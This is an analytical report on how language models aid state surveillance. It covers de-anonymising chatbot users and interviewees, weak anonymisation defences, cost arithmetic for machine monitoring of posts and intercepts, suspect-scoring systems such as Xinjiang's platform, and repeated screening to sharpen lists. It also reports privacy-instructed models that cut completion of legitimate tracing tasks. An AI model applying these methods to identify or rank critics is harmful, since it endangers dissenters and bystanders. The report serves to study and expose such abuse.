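Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied the risk that an AI company could identify anonymous users without a web search in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* Some services pass people's questions on to an AI company without revealing who asked, but the company still sees the text and may hold earlier conversations that the same people had while logged in. The researchers took more than 175,000 conversations from over 25,000 users, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous, and used embeddings to match each of those conversations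 to the older ones.

The researchers set the threshold so that the system wrongly matched 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of programmers using coding assistants, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. However, the test included only about 30 such programmers with a history. Among general chatbot users, who numbered 500 to 1,500 depending on the test, the system linked at least one conversation for up to 10%, compared with at most 1% for random guessing.

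A 10% rate of false matches is far too high for naming suspects. If half the anonymous users had a history with the company, a list of matched general users would contain at least one wrong person for every right one. Investigators could still use the list to decide whom to look at more closely. They would need the company's records to compile it, so the danger is greatest where the state controls the company or can compel it to hand over those records.

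### Masking names and rewriting text

The usual defence is software that masks names, places and organisations. Wen and Li tested this and other defences on 143 of their interviews, each previously solved by at least one configuration. They measured the average success of 12 configurations.

| Defence | Interviewees identified, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
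| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |
| Model instructed to protect privacy | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one configuration could still identify 85.3% of the interviewees. Most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of years, whereas masking software looks for names. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a comparison of anonymisation tools on synthetic texts, found that even the best tools also struggle with names in unusual spellings or formats. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, but some models detected the contradictions, treated them as errors in the transcript, and still identified the right person.

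Rewriting can protect people better if it targets the passages that might identify them. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 real Anthropic interviews that an agent had previously linked to a particular person or small group. With names masked, agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53 interviewees, depending on the model. The researchers then had a model find the passages that might identify each interviewee, replace only those, and check the result. After this, agents could identify between zero and seven.

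Rewriting the interviews also removed useful content. The rewritten versions kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with 96% with masking alone. With the most aggressive method they tried, which adds random noise to the wording, nobody could be identified, but none of that information could be recovered. A human rights group that publishes testimony faces a worse version of this trade-off, because the date, place and army unit that make the testimony worth publishing may also identify the witness.

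Pham and colleagues tested tools that rewrote the chatbot users' conversations to change their style or remove identifying details, but the matching worked almost as well as before. They counted a user as identified if the system linked any one of that user's conversations, so a defence had to work on all of them.

### Telling a model not to name anyone

The last row of the table shows the results when an instruction not to identify anybody was placed before the task. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody in the 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick still named somebody in 139 of them.

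Models often found the right name but withheld it from their answers. Wen and Li found that the right name had appeared in the search results for 37% of the answers without a name. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody correctly in its answers but had retrieved the name for 62% of the interviews. Of all the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person, sometimes with their employer and field of research. An official could read the name in the search log or, without access to the log, type the description into a search engine.

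Privacy instructions can also get in the way of legitimate work. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common. When they asked for an ordinary business analysis without mentioning identification, Claude 4.5 still identified that person in 70% to 80% of cases. A privacy instruction reduced this to 7%. But when the task was to trace a particular customer, for example to investigate fake reviews, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's completion rate from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's completion rate fell only from 87% to 82%, with almost no identifications.

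This kind of instruction can stop a company's own service from identifying people by accident, but it doesn't protect against a security agency that runs the model itself, because the agency chooses the instructions.

### A petition in Mongolia and an account on X

There is little public evidence of how governments have used chatbots for this purpose. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two users, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, whose accounts the company banned. One asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and the other asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. ChatGPT returned only publicly available information, which did not include the organisers' identities or the account's sources of funding.

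The restriction to public information offers limited reassurance, because the Hacker News agent also found its 226 names on the open web. The organisers were probably protected in this case because the request gave ChatGPT so little to work with. The experiments used long interviews or hundreds of posts by one person, who also had a public profile to match. A petition is usually short and may have several authors, and bank records reveal more about an account's funding than its posts do. The two failures are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an official uploaded a critic's entire posting history.

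They are also old by the standards of this technology. With web search, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people in the 143 interviews before any defence was applied, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. Part of that difference is due to model size. OpenAI calls its cases a "limited snapshot", drawn from individuals who used ChatGPT rather than from large-scale adoption by an institution.

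## Searching social media and intercepted messages for dissent

Before investigators can try to unmask a critic, they have to find the critic's account, which means searching what a great many people write and say, most of it of no political interest. In China, private firms do much of this work. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) links the industry's growth to a 2016 directive that made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to public controversies. Police and propaganda departments bought monitoring services, and so did universities, hospitals and tax bureaus, because an outcry they failed to contain could damage officials' careers. Much of what these services look for is therefore ordinary complaints.

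### From a stream of messages to a report

A language model can translate messages for an official, sort them, pick out particular details and summarise them. Suppose a woman in a border town posts in Kazakh that the clinic has turned her mother away again and that the neighbours will wait outside it on Friday. The model translates the post into the official's language and labels the subject as health care and the stance as critical of the local government. If the official has asked about planned gatherings, it also notes the place and the day. It then includes the post in a summary reporting that anger at the clinic is growing and that people plan to gather there. For phone calls, software first turns the speech into text.

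A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If the translation turns "wait outside the clinic" into "blockade the clinic", the model will correctly label the mistranslated text, and the summary will include a warning about a blockade. An official who doesn't know Kazakh is unlikely to notice the error.

### Irony, allusion and new slang

Chinese internet users used to call censorship "harmonisation", or *hexie*. When filters blocked the word, users wrote "river crab", which sounds nearly the same in Chinese. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes how the filters missed the new term, so a human moderator was needed to understand the post. A language model can often work out the meaning from context, such as when a post says that a river crab deleted somebody's article.

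Irony is harder to detect because it can use the same words as sincere praise. "Another triumph for our leaders" would probably be sincere under a report about a new railway, but ironic under a report about a flooded one. Neither a model nor a person could tell which was meant from the comment alone.

The tests of political text described earlier, which concerned party politics, mostly in the United States, give only a rough idea of how much this matters. Models did well on statements written to express a position. They did badly on single forum posts, but improved when given a summary of the writer's earlier posts. There seem to be no comparable published results for ironic or coded criticism of an authoritarian government, and none of the monitoring systems described below has a published error rate.

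Accounts also conflict on how well Chinese systems understand sarcasm and context. According to The Insider, they now do so well enough that companies no longer need large numbers of moderators. But *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed more than 100 advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a sense for news. Baidu, which sells a moderation system to other companies, says software makes the first pass and people deal with satire, coded speech and remarks that depend on context. This evidence suggests that companies still need quite a few reviewers because software doesn't do the job as well. The advertisements don't show how many posts each reviewer now handles, however, and models have improved since 2025.

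Reviewers also know things that aren't in the posts, such as what the Communist Party currently forbids. A story that was allowed one day may be banned the next, and the training data of a model finished months earlier won't include the change, so someone has to supply it.

### Languages with little text online

Models learn a language from large amounts of text, and some languages have little of it online. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans and 6 million Mongolians, too few for a company to earn back the cost of a good model. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other large commercial models handle these languages poorly, and that millions of people post in languages that the Chinese-language censorship systems can't filter. They don't quantify the models' errors.

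In 2023 China's Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. It aims to build a platform that monitors public opinion in these languages, gives early warning and supports decisions. The laboratory also collects material from countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, so the platform could also monitor Uyghurs in Central Asia and Tibetans in Nepal. According to Ryan and colleagues, some systems of this kind have reached the testing stage.

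The quality of Tibetan-language monitoring models is difficult to judge from outside. Tibetan Review describes a large Tibetan language model, SunshineGLM V1.0. A user quoted in the International Campaign for Tibet's *DeepZang* complained that a Tibetan AI app produced nonsense translations, though that is one person's opinion of one app. If the monitoring models are similarly weak, Tibetans won't necessarily be safer. A weak model misses some criticism but also misreads some innocent posts, and few of the officials who receive its reports may be able to check the original text.

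Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, had a similar problem with Arabic. Existing models could process the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the dialects people speak, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. Transcripts of everyday conversation are scarce on the internet, but the unit had intercepted Palestinians' calls and messages. One source said it had trained a model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly from these. Even a call with no intelligence value, such as one in which someone says they are waiting outside a school, helps a model learn the dialect. A state that already intercepts a minority's conversations may therefore be able to build a model of its dialect that no company would find profitable.

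### The cost of reading a million posts

A person who spends ten seconds on each post needs about 2,800 hours to read a million of them, which is 16 months of full-time work. In the job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected, the most common pay for a content reviewer was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At those wages, reading a million posts costs about $6,700 to $13,500.

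AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The Insider compares a price of $4.40 for Chinese models with $25 for American ones, presumably per million tokens. If each post and its instructions take 200 tokens and the model's answer takes ten, processing a million posts would use 210 million tokens and cost about $920 at the lower price or $5,250 at the higher one.

These appear to be prices for large models, and small models usually cost much less. At a tenth of the lower price, the bill would be $92, roughly 1% of the reviewers' wages. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays for hardware and electricity instead. If its machines processed 5,000 tokens a second, they would finish in about 12 hours.

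At Chinese wages, the large American model saves little money compared with the cheapest reviewers. A ministry could roughly match its speed by assigning 100 people, who would finish in 28 hours. The model makes more difference to a county police office that doesn't have 100 people to spare or needs to read a foreign language. Ohlberg notes that Chinese firms are short of staff with the language skills to work on foreign platforms.

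Somebody still has to check what the model flags. Suppose that 1,000 of the million posts call for a protest, and that the model finds 900 of them but also flags 2% of the others. It flags 20,880 posts in all, and fewer than one in twenty is a real call to protest. The flags alone would be a terrible basis for arrests, but they save a lot of labour, because a person can check the flagged posts in 58 hours instead of reading all of the posts in 2,800. Even an inaccurate model can therefore be worth using, and the harm to bystanders depends on whether officials check the posts it flags.

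Showing the model 20 earlier posts by each writer, to help it recognise irony, would also increase the amount of text about tenfold. At $4.40 per million tokens, the bill would rise to roughly $9,700, which is no cheaper than using the reviewers. Officials could avoid most of that expense by adding the earlier posts only for messages the model had already flagged.

### Sales pitches, code and systems in use

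Public evidence about actual monitoring systems comes from leaks, banned chatbot accounts and anonymous insiders. Some of it shows only what a seller promised.

| System | Claimed purpose | Evidence that it was built | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qianyue, a Chinese monitoring tool | Find protests abroad and inform the authorities | Code that a user debugged | Only the seller's claims |
| The "probe", a similar tool | Scan six platforms for a government client | None | None |
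| Leaked Chinese dataset | Sort articles for public opinion monitoring | 133,000 items with instructions | Owner and exact purpose unknown |
| GoLaxy, a Beijing data company | Profile people and influence them | Profiles in leaked files | Reported tracking of Twitter accounts in 2020 |
| Unit 8200's large model | Answer questions about individuals | In training in late 2024 | Unclear |
| Unit 8200's smaller models | Sort and translate intercepted messages | Described by several insiders | In use, according to the same insiders |
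| Spider, a Russian system | Identify activists and forecast protests | Developers failed to finish it | None |

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a protest-monitoring tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, according to its report *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025). The tool collected posts from platforms including X, Facebook and Telegram, according to its sales pitch. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the tool's findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify the sales pitch or the claims.

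The code is stronger evidence that the tool was real, because someone debugging a program has usually started building it. The model most often listed in the code as the source of the tool's analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, the small open-weight model that did barely better than chance when Lee and colleagues had it guess people's party from single Reddit texts. Finding a protest is much easier, because an announcement normally gives a place and a time, and the organisers want people to see it. A free model that runs on an ordinary computer could plausibly do what the pitch described, but OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone ever deployed the tool.

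In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user who had asked ChatGPT for help with promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". The user said it would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user didn't use ChatGPT for the monitoring itself, and there is no independent evidence that the tool existed.

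A later case comes closer to showing routine use. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The operations reportedly employed hundreds of people and used locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, for tasks such as monitoring and profiling targets. Status reports are more credible than advertisements because their readers can check on the work, though subordinates also exaggerate to their superiors.

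#### A dataset on an unsecured server

The leaked dataset contains news articles and posts, each with an instruction telling a language model to assign it to one of 38 categories. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese search company Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives its size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. Most of the material that China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) examined dated from February to December 2024. The instruction's stated aim is to filter information for public opinion monitoring. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. One article advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

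Commentators have called this a dataset for training a censorship model. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information far more efficient and fine-grained. But the categories alone would not identify dissent, because they sort texts by subject. An official announcement about a corrupt mayor and an angry post about the same mayor could end up together, and separating them would require sorting again by stance. The sorting was also inconsistent, as articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two different categories. Nobody has established who owned the dataset or whether a government agency chose the categories.

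#### GoLaxy's profiles

GoLaxy is a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the documents listed profiles of 2,000 American public figures, at least 117 Republican members of Congress and thousands of right-wing influencers. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the company built profiles from social media data and used them to approach people through AI-generated personas. It also reports that researchers at Geedge Networks, which makes internet censorship equipment, explored using language models on intercepted data.

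A Chinese profile poses little risk to a member of Congress but more to people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy* summarises reports that the company tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's National Security Law. This was two years before ChatGPT, so GoLaxy must have done it without today's language models. The company has since said that DeepSeek's models improved its monitoring, but this is a marketing claim. Ohlberg found that fully automatic systems for spreading propaganda were still largely in testing and that most firms still relied on human operators.

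GoLaxy denied the reports, but while The New York Times was seeking its comment, the researchers saw pages disappear from the company's website, including a section on its relationships with government. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the documents name a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese military and the government's Taiwan Affairs Office as clients.

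#### Intercepted calls in the West Bank

The strongest evidence that language models help select people for arrest comes from the West Bank and concerns Unit 8200's smaller models. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these models transcribe Palestinians' conversations, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. Two sources said the army uses them to find people who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. A third source described a model that picks out Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking".

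Commanders used to depend on the unit's language centres. With the translation, they can read intercepted messages in Hebrew themselves and choose suspects from lists that keep growing. One source said that a division commander sometimes simply wants 100 arrests a month. The sources said that arrests had become much more frequent, and several added that vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge or trial for renewable six-month terms.

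A more accurate model might not help the people on these lists. It may be good at recognising anger, and anger at the occupation is presumably common among people who live under it. The list would be long and mostly correct about who was angry, but it would be of little use in predicting who would attack anyone. An army that can detain people on weak grounds can use such a list to meet any detention quota.

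These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the army did not answer specific questions about them. It said that professionals apply a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. The large model's existence is better established, because the officer who said he led the project discussed it at a public conference. Its main attraction was that officers could ask about people in ordinary language, for example whether two people had ever met. It is not publicly known whether officers now use it this way.

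#### Russia, Belarus and Iran

Governments that want such a system and have the data for it may still be unable to build it. According to The Insider, a department of Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, hired Mikord, a company in Kazan, to build a system called Spider. It was meant to collect Russian and foreign media reports, combine them with the FSB's own files, identify activists and forecast protests. The developers couldn't make it run stably across the open internet and the FSB's closed network or connect it properly to language models. The FSB suspended the project, and duty officers went on compiling their daily summaries with older tools. Technical experts also doubt that Russia's internet regulator has the computing power to pass all traffic through complex models in real time, though it can still analyse stored traffic more slowly.

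In Belarus, the security services run programs that collect messages, comments and reactions from Telegram channels and chats and compare them with databases to find opposition sympathisers. It's unclear whether the programs include a language model, and much of this work doesn't need one. The Iranian systems that The Insider describes identify faces, mainly those of women without headscarves, and don't analyse text.

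### Coded language and private channels

People write differently when they know software reads their posts, but some of their methods for evading it no longer work. Chinese users once turned critical texts into images, then flipped them upside down or added visual noise, because older software could read only clean, upright text. The Insider reports that current models read such images easily.

New code words last longer because a model may never have seen them, but they are hard to spread widely without censors learning them too. Five friends can agree that "going for noodles" means a meeting, but thousands of strangers would need an explanation, which may reach a censor. Ryan and colleagues collected advertisements for reviewers whose duties include reporting new slang and coded political references so that engineers can improve the software. A general language model may need only a one-sentence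 explanation of a new term.

A code word can still help protesters if officials don't learn its meaning until the protest is over, but the people who used it can be identified later. Once officials learn that "noodles" was a code word, they can have a model search last month's posts again, at the prices worked out above, and find everyone who wrote about noodles that week, including some people who were only talking about food.

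Private channels also protect people by keeping the text out of the state's hands, though some do this better than others. On the Chinese messaging app WeChat, a forbidden message may appear as sent on the writer's screen but never reach the recipient. Tencent, which owns WeChat, also sells companies a system that can check workplace group chats, nicknames and announcements. Police officers can join Telegram groups that admit strangers. Ordinary phone calls used to be fairly safe for most people because someone had to listen to them, but software in Russia now turns intercepted calls into text.

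End-to-end encryption offers better protection because only the participants' own devices can decrypt a message. A language model can't summarise a message that the state has collected only in encrypted form, however good the model becomes. Police can get around the encryption by seizing one participant's unlocked phone. A model can then go through several years of group chats in minutes, including other members' messages, while an officer would need days to read them.

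## Setting criteria of suspicion and ranking people by them

A search of posts, calls and chats usually produces more names than the police can pursue, so someone has to decide whom to pursue first. Instructions from superiors are often vague, such as to find the "high-risk" or the "unreliable". Before officials or software can carry them out, someone has to define those words using information in the files.

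### From an order to a list

Suppose a governor tells the police chief of a town of 50,000 people to find its high-risk residents before a party congress. The chief takes "high-risk" to mean likely to protest. No file records that, so the chief uses three things that are on file. A resident gets three points for having protested before, one for having a relative in prison, and one for having filed a complaint against the town. A computer adds up the points. Thirty people score five, 400 score three or more, and 6,000 score at least one. Officers can visit about 400 homes before the congress, so the chief sets the threshold at three.

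The governor's order left the chief to decide what "high-risk" meant, which criteria to use and how many points each was worth. The order set no threshold either, so the number of available officers determined it. A man who marched against a rubbish tip ten years ago will now get a visit as a high-risk resident.

His score of three doesn't correspond to any known probability either. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of protesting go on to protest. The chief could check the system's calibration only by leaving people alone and counting how many protested.

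### What counted as suspicious in Xinjiang

The best-documented system of this kind, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, predates today's language models. It is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. From late 2016 the Chinese government detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there en masse, with up to one million held in "political education" camps, according to credible estimates. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the mobile app that officers used to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it.

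Officers used the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type and car, and to say whether the person belonged to any of 36 "person types" singled out for special attention. Some types were plainly religious or political, such as people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. Others described people who used an abnormal amount of electricity, or who seldom used their front door and didn't socialise with their neighbours. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

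Several criteria covered both a behaviour and its opposite. Officers had to look into people who moved into an area and people who moved out of it, as well as people who used foreign messaging apps and people who had given up their smartphones. A long list of criteria can cover a large part of the population even if each one fits few people. If each of the 36 types fitted only 1% of people, independently of the others, about 30% of people would fit at least one (1 − 0.99³⁶). Real criteria overlap, which would reduce that share.

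Accounts differ on how sophisticated the platform was. ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, quotes the document expert James Mulvenon, who called it a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement with artificial intelligence. In the app's code, Human Rights Watch found mostly simple conditional rules, such as one requiring officers to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. The code is stronger evidence than an expert's impression, but it covers only the app. The workings of the central system remained largely unknown, and it may have used more complex methods.

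### What followed for the people flagged

According to Human Rights Watch (2018), officials had to act on the platform's alerts the same day, for example by visiting the person flagged. They weighed each alert alongside other information, such as the person's "general performance" at study meetings. Two witnesses said they had seen the platform's interface generate lists of people for the police to round up. People could be sent to prison or a camp, placed under house arrest, or banned from entering public places or leaving the area where they were registered.

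In about a week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang. Leaked bulletins that ICIJ obtained show what happened to them, and the Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Placed under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
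| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

Police could not find some of the people they did not detain. Others had died, and someone else was using their identity cards. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but the experts ICIJ consulted judged them authentic.

The police may have cleared some of the 419 people missing from the breakdown, but they are very unlikely to have cleared many others. Either the platform was extraordinarily accurate, or the checks did little to test whether it had flagged the right people.

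Evidence from a different set of detainees points strongly to the second explanation. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture whom officials sent to camps after the platform had apparently flagged them. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of them, without alleging that any had committed or planned violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of something a relative had done. One woman was listed because of four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Officials sent one man to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him.

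Some criteria were poor predictors, even by the authorities' own figures. One bulletin counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Zapya in Xinjiang, of whom 32, or about one in 58,000, had joined what the government considered terrorist organisations. Yet the Aksu list includes use of the app among the reasons for detention.

Arrest quotas then weakened the link between the criteria and the arrests. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that officers had at first looked for people who spread terrorist videos or funded a banned group. Once every locality had a quota, they arrested people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. The authorities built more camps when the existing ones ran out of room.

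### What a language model can add

People wrote the platform's criteria, and officers had to reduce each household to ticked boxes and numbers. A language model can do both jobs. If an official asks what makes a resident high-risk, the model can draft criteria in seconds, with a proposed weight and a reason for each. It can then apply criteria too vague for a conditional rule, such as "acts suspiciously", to an informer's notes, and write a paragraph justifying each person's score.

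Nobody appears to have tested whether the criteria a model writes predict dissent, or whether the people it scores highest are more likely to protest than their neighbours. A plausible explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce one for almost anything. It could describe a man who uses an encrypted messenger as hiding his contacts, and describe a man who has stopped using a phone the same way, though the second man may just have lost his. Such an explanation adds no facts to his file, but a supervisor may find it harder to dismiss than a score alone.

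Repression makes such criteria hard to test. If the police detain everyone on the list, they never find out what those people would have done. The Chinese government pointed to three years without a terrorist attack in Xinjiang as proof that its camps worked, but one would expect the same result if hardly any of the detainees had been planning an attack.

#### A warning system for an undefined group

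A surveillance project can reach the proposal stage without a clear definition of whom it targets. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling, a category that was not defined further.

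Comparing bookings with a list of names is ordinary record matching and doesn't require a language model. The harm depends mainly on how people get onto the list. If the list drew on police records like those in Xinjiang, a woman whose sister had phoned from abroad could set off an alert by booking a train to Shanghai. A tool of this kind might also close a gap in the older Xinjiang platform, which may not have been connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China. Human Rights Watch raised that possibility because the platform's app let officers note that a missing person had left the region.

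The user did not ask ChatGPT to build the tool, and OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used it. The case is therefore evidence that someone wanted such a tool, and ChatGPT is known only to have helped with the wording.

#### Geedge Networks and its shortage of chips

Geedge Networks, a censorship equipment maker whose files leaked in September 2025, did more technical work. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the leak contained 572 GiB of documents, source code and programs from Geedge and a related laboratory. The paper uses the leak to study which websites Geedge's customers block, so it doesn't provide evidence about the company's use of language models.

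The evidence about language models comes from Benson and Goldstein, who read the minutes and progress reports of Geedge's research teams. The teams explored using language models to combine location histories, social ties and browsing records into behavioural profiles of people deemed "harmful". They hoped to predict what those people would do next and with whom. As with "high-risk", someone would have to decide who counted as "harmful".

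Analysing intercepted data on this scale takes many advanced chips, known as GPUs, and Geedge was short of them. The United States had restricted exports of the best ones to China in October 2022. A year later it also restricted the A800, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In Geedge's papers from 2024, researchers discussed "GPU limitations" and then turned to simpler methods, particularly knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores people, places and devices as points and the relations between them as labelled links. It can show that two phones spent the night at the same address without a language model. The researchers also looked for ways to get more out of the A800s they had, including training a model in two stages.

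Benson and Goldstein conclude that the shortage slowed Geedge down. The timing fits, but they are arguing for stricter export controls, and there are other reasons to choose a knowledge graph, which costs little to run and lets an analyst trace each link back to a record. The papers also end in 2024, and models that run on modest hardware have improved since.

It is unknown how accurate the profiles were, or would have been. Benson and Goldstein accept that such systems may predict less well than their designers hope, but point out that a bad prediction can still put a harmless person under suspicion. Geedge has exported its monitoring systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, so customers outside China might also buy a profiling tool that appeared to work.

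### Rare targets in a large population

In the earlier example of a city, more than nine in ten of the people flagged were the wrong ones. That share rises further when targets are rarer, even if the system finds nearly all of them. Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, which is the share of people who are not targets but whom the system flags anyway. Then

precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F).

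In a population of 1,000,000 that includes 100 organisers of a protest movement, the base rate b is 0.0001. A system with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 99 of the organisers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 people on the list, just under 1% are organisers.

These error rates are far lower than any that researchers have reached in inferring politics from ordinary writing. For half the names on the list to be right, the police would need to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%, or one bystander in 10,000. Raising recall to 100% would add only one more organiser to the list.

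The police could check the names by hand. At 20 minutes each, the 10,098 names would take 3,366 hours, or about four weeks' work for 20 officers.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that repression by prediction has a limit that better technology can't remove. If a government sets a low threshold for suspicion, it catches more of its opponents but also punishes many harmless people, which causes anger. Raising the threshold avoids some of that anger but leaves real opponents free to organise. They call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

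Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why the problem should persist. Opponents are rare, so the arithmetic above applies however much computing power a state has. People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so past patterns become a poor guide to current behaviour. Finally, officials and vendors distort the data. Local officials may suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability or inflate them when their superiors demand vigilance, and vendors overstate their software's reliability. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm that person's identity.

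The Xinjiang official's account to Human Rights Watch supports the point about distorted data. When the platform lost track of somebody, officers had to find out where the person had been. They had too many of these tasks to do properly, so they asked leading questions, such as whether the person had been working in the fields, and entered the expected answer. As a result, the platform held records of checks that nobody had really made.

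The evidence that false positives force a government to back down is weaker. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect "threshold whiplash", in which the state tightens control at sensitive moments and loosens it abruptly after a backlash. Their main example is China's Covid health codes, whose colours determined who could travel or enter public places. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. After demonstrations in several cities that November, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions, though it also detained some of the demonstrators.

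The demonstrators, however, were angry about lockdowns as well as individual codes. The red codes in Henan were a deliberate abuse, so they aren't evidence about a system's prediction errors. Covid rules also affected nearly everyone in China, including the majority whose goodwill the government most needs, whereas a search for opponents may mainly affect a minority with few ways to resist.

### Reading the flagged names again

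Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" holds for a single reading at a given error rate, but a language model makes it easy to read the flagged files again. Suppose a second model examines only the 10,098 people whom the first one flagged, with the same error rates and with mistakes unrelated to the first model's. It would flag 98 of the 99 organisers (99%) and 100 of the 9,999 others (1%), so about half of the people still flagged would be organisers. A third reading under the same assumptions would leave 97 organisers and one other person.

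If each file contained 10,000 tokens, the second reading would cost about $440, a trivial amount for a state, based on the earlier figure of $4.40 per million tokens for Chinese models.

However, this result holds only if the errors are independent, and they seldom are, as with repeated guesses about a person's party. Both models read the same file, may have learned from much the same web text, and will probably work from the same criteria. If the criteria treat a foreign phone call as a danger sign, every model that applies them correctly will flag the same harmless people. The table shows what happens if the second reading still keeps 99% of the organisers but repeats more of the first reading's mistakes.

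| False positives that the second reading repeats | Organisers left | Others left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

No published measurement seems to show which row is closest to the truth for a search of this kind. Even in the middle row, police spending 20 minutes per name could check the remaining people in 366 hours instead of 3,366. They could also reduce the overlap by basing the second reading on different evidence, such as records of whom a person met.

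A second reading therefore makes the dilemma less severe for a state that wants to be precise and has several kinds of data. But it can't find the organisers the first reading missed, and these are likely to include the most cautious ones, who leave little for any model to read.

### When false positives cost the government little

The dilemma also assumes that false positives hurt the government. How much they matter to its choice of threshold can be put in a simple rule. Let C be the cost to the government of detaining a harmless person, and M the cost of leaving an organiser free. If the government cares only about these two costs, it will detain anyone whose probability of being an organiser is higher than

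C ÷ (C + M).

If the government thinks that missing an organiser is 200 times as bad as detaining a bystander, its threshold for detaining someone is a 1 in 201 chance, or about 0.5%, that the person is an organiser. The people on the list of 10,098 have an average probability of almost 1%, so by its own reckoning the government would do better to detain them all than to leave them all free, even though 9,999 of them are harmless. The suffering of those 9,999 affects the calculation only as far as it causes trouble for the government.

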